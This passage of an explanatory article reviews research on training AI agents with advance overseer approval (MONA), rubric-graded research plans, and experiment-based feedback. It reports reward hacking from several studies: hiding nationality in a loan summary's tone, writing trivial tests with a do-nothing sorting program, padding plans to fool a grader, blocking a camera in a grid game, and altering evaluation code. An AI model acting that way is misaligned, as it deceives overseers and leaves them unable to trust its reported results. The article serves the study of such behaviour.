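This test shows the benefit of withholding credit for later results, but it provides little evidence of how well approval guides a plan. The overseer contributed only a penalty for mentioning nationality, and the penalty had little effect. When the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions in one run, the agent with ordinary training still hid nationality in the tone.

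#### How far ahead the model can plan

Under MONA, a model learns long-term strategies only as far as its overseer can foresee their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have rated it poorly. A MONA agent would therefore have been unlikely to learn it.

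A MONA agent can do more than copy its overseer. If the overseer can accurately judge how well an expert would do from any position, an agent that always takes the step the overseer rates highest will do at least as well as the expert, and sometimes better. If the overseer could judge future value perfectly, the agent would find the best possible strategy.

MONA also does not prevent all reward hacking. A model can still win approval for a single step by flattering or misleading the overseer, or by writing code that returns the answers a test expects. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future systems whose strategies people cannot evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

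### Grading plans against written criteria

Training an AI on advance approval requires judging a huge number of plans, which would be slow and expensive with human experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used written grading criteria instead. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. One goal was to improve the instructions AI models receive for using software tools, and one of its criteria required the method to be fully automatic.

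The model in training was given only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A copy of the model from before training marked the plan against the criteria and some general guidelines, and the reward was the share of criteria the plan met. Because the copy had the criteria to check against, it could mark plans that were better than its own.

To check the gains, 25 experts compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal.

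| Question | Experts favouring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70% |
| Which meets the requirements better? | 77% |
| Which is more thorough and rigorous? | 73% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 44% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36% |

The experts expected better results from the trained model's plans, but nobody carried them out. In the experiment where researchers carried out AI-generated ideas, those ideas lost their lead over human ones, so the 73% is weak evidence about actual results. The low marks for clarity and feasibility also suggest that some of the improvement might disappear in practice.

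For medicine and other sciences, Goel and colleagues used three leading language models as judges and measured relative improvements of 12% to 22%. On the machine-learning plans, language-model judges agreed only modestly with the experts (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Training for too long also taught the model to exploit its grader. After about 120 training steps, the marks from the copy grading the plans kept rising, but a stronger model's marks no longer rose as fast. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the copy to overrate them. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100.

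Some criteria may also have been too easy to satisfy. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *PaperGym* that 31% of the criteria in the machine-learning set could be inferred from the research goal alone, so a plan could earn marks by restating the goal. Some overlap is reasonable, since a good plan should respect the stated requirements. *PaperGym* reduced the share to under 4% by taking the goal from a paper's introduction and background and the criteria mostly from its methods and experiments. However, a good plan may lose marks under these criteria if its approach differs from the paper's. Training a small model on them raised its average score on five tests from 33.7 to 38.6 out of 100, but only language models did the marking.

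### Learning from experiments

When research runs on a computer, a developer can test the plans instead of asking anyone to judge them. Si and colleagues did this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* for the mathematics training task described earlier and for the task of training a small language model to a fixed standard in less time.

They first used the results to guide a search, without retraining the model that proposed ideas. In each round, they gave the model earlier ideas and their results. It combined the strengths of the ideas that had beaten the standard method and also proposed completely new ones. The table shows the best results within ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas.

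| Task | Standard method | Best result from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human mathematics result came from a Stanford class, and the human training time came from a public competition. On the training-time task, the search also did better than proposing the same number of ideas without feedback. The 69.4% is probably somewhat too high because it is the best result from many trials. Nobody tested whether the winning ideas also work for larger models.

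Reinforcement learning on the same kind of results was less successful. It raised the average accuracy of the ideas for the mathematics task from 25% to 34%, counting failed runs as zero, but the best ideas did not improve. On the training-time task, two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 of 128 by the end, which Si and colleagues describe as converging on "safe, simple ideas".

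Much of this is probably due to how the reward treated failed runs. Suppose a failed run scores zero, a simple idea runs 90% of the time and reaches 50% accuracy, and a complicated one runs 30% of the time and reaches 65%. Their average rewards are 45 and 19.5, so training favours the simple idea. But a researcher who tried ten ideas like the complicated one would need only one to run, and would have a 97% chance of that happening. Critics of grant panels worry that reviewers prefer cautious projects, and rewarding average results can create the same preference even when no reviewers are involved.

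### What weak forecasts cost

Training a model on an overseer's approval does little to improve results if that approval is only weakly correlated with them. Suppose the correlation is 0.19, the value estimated for NIH panels, and training raises the approval of the model's plans by two standard deviations. If the relationship stayed the same, results would improve by only 0.38 standard deviations. The real gain could be smaller because training also favors plans that the overseer overrates, as the superfluous details in the experiment by Goel and colleagues suggest.

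A simple game that Farquhar and colleagues used shows the drawback more directly. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compared ordinary training, MONA with perfect approval, and MONA with approval from a model trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour.

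| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer preserved safety but lost most of the usefulness. However, that run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiments, so the overseer's poor approval decisions may not explain the whole loss. Heath also points out that an agent has little opportunity to cheat if it fails at nearly everything.

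A developer can compensate for a weak overseer by letting the model learn from actual rewards over the next few steps and using approval only for what comes after. In the original experiments with this game, looking further ahead helped when approval was inaccurate, but agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera.

### What an overseer misses in the results

With training on results, the measured outcome can improve while the real one gets worse. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, an agent wrote ten tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward if it passed them. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned a higher reward than the MONA agent, but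 its programs did worse on proper tests that it had not written.

The automated research experiments had similar problems. While Si and colleagues were developing the training-time task, models repeatedly changed the program in ways that let it see the text it was supposed to predict. The researchers fixed the evaluation settings and made the program predict one word fragment at a time. In the mathematics task, they kept the scoring code where the AI systems could not change it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that when research agents can read and modify the program that checks their work, their cheating often takes several steps.

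Such safeguards work only against tricks someone has anticipated. Results are also slow or dangerous to collect in fields such as medicine, where a bad plan could harm patients before anyone learns it was bad.

More accurate forecasts, perhaps from a model trained to forecast, could help an overseer avoid both problems, depending on which results they predict. A more accurate forecast of the measured reward makes advance approval safer only if the overseer can also see how the plan would earn that reward. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of a loan summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model would make from it, and the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. They warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary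 without knowing why it scored so well.
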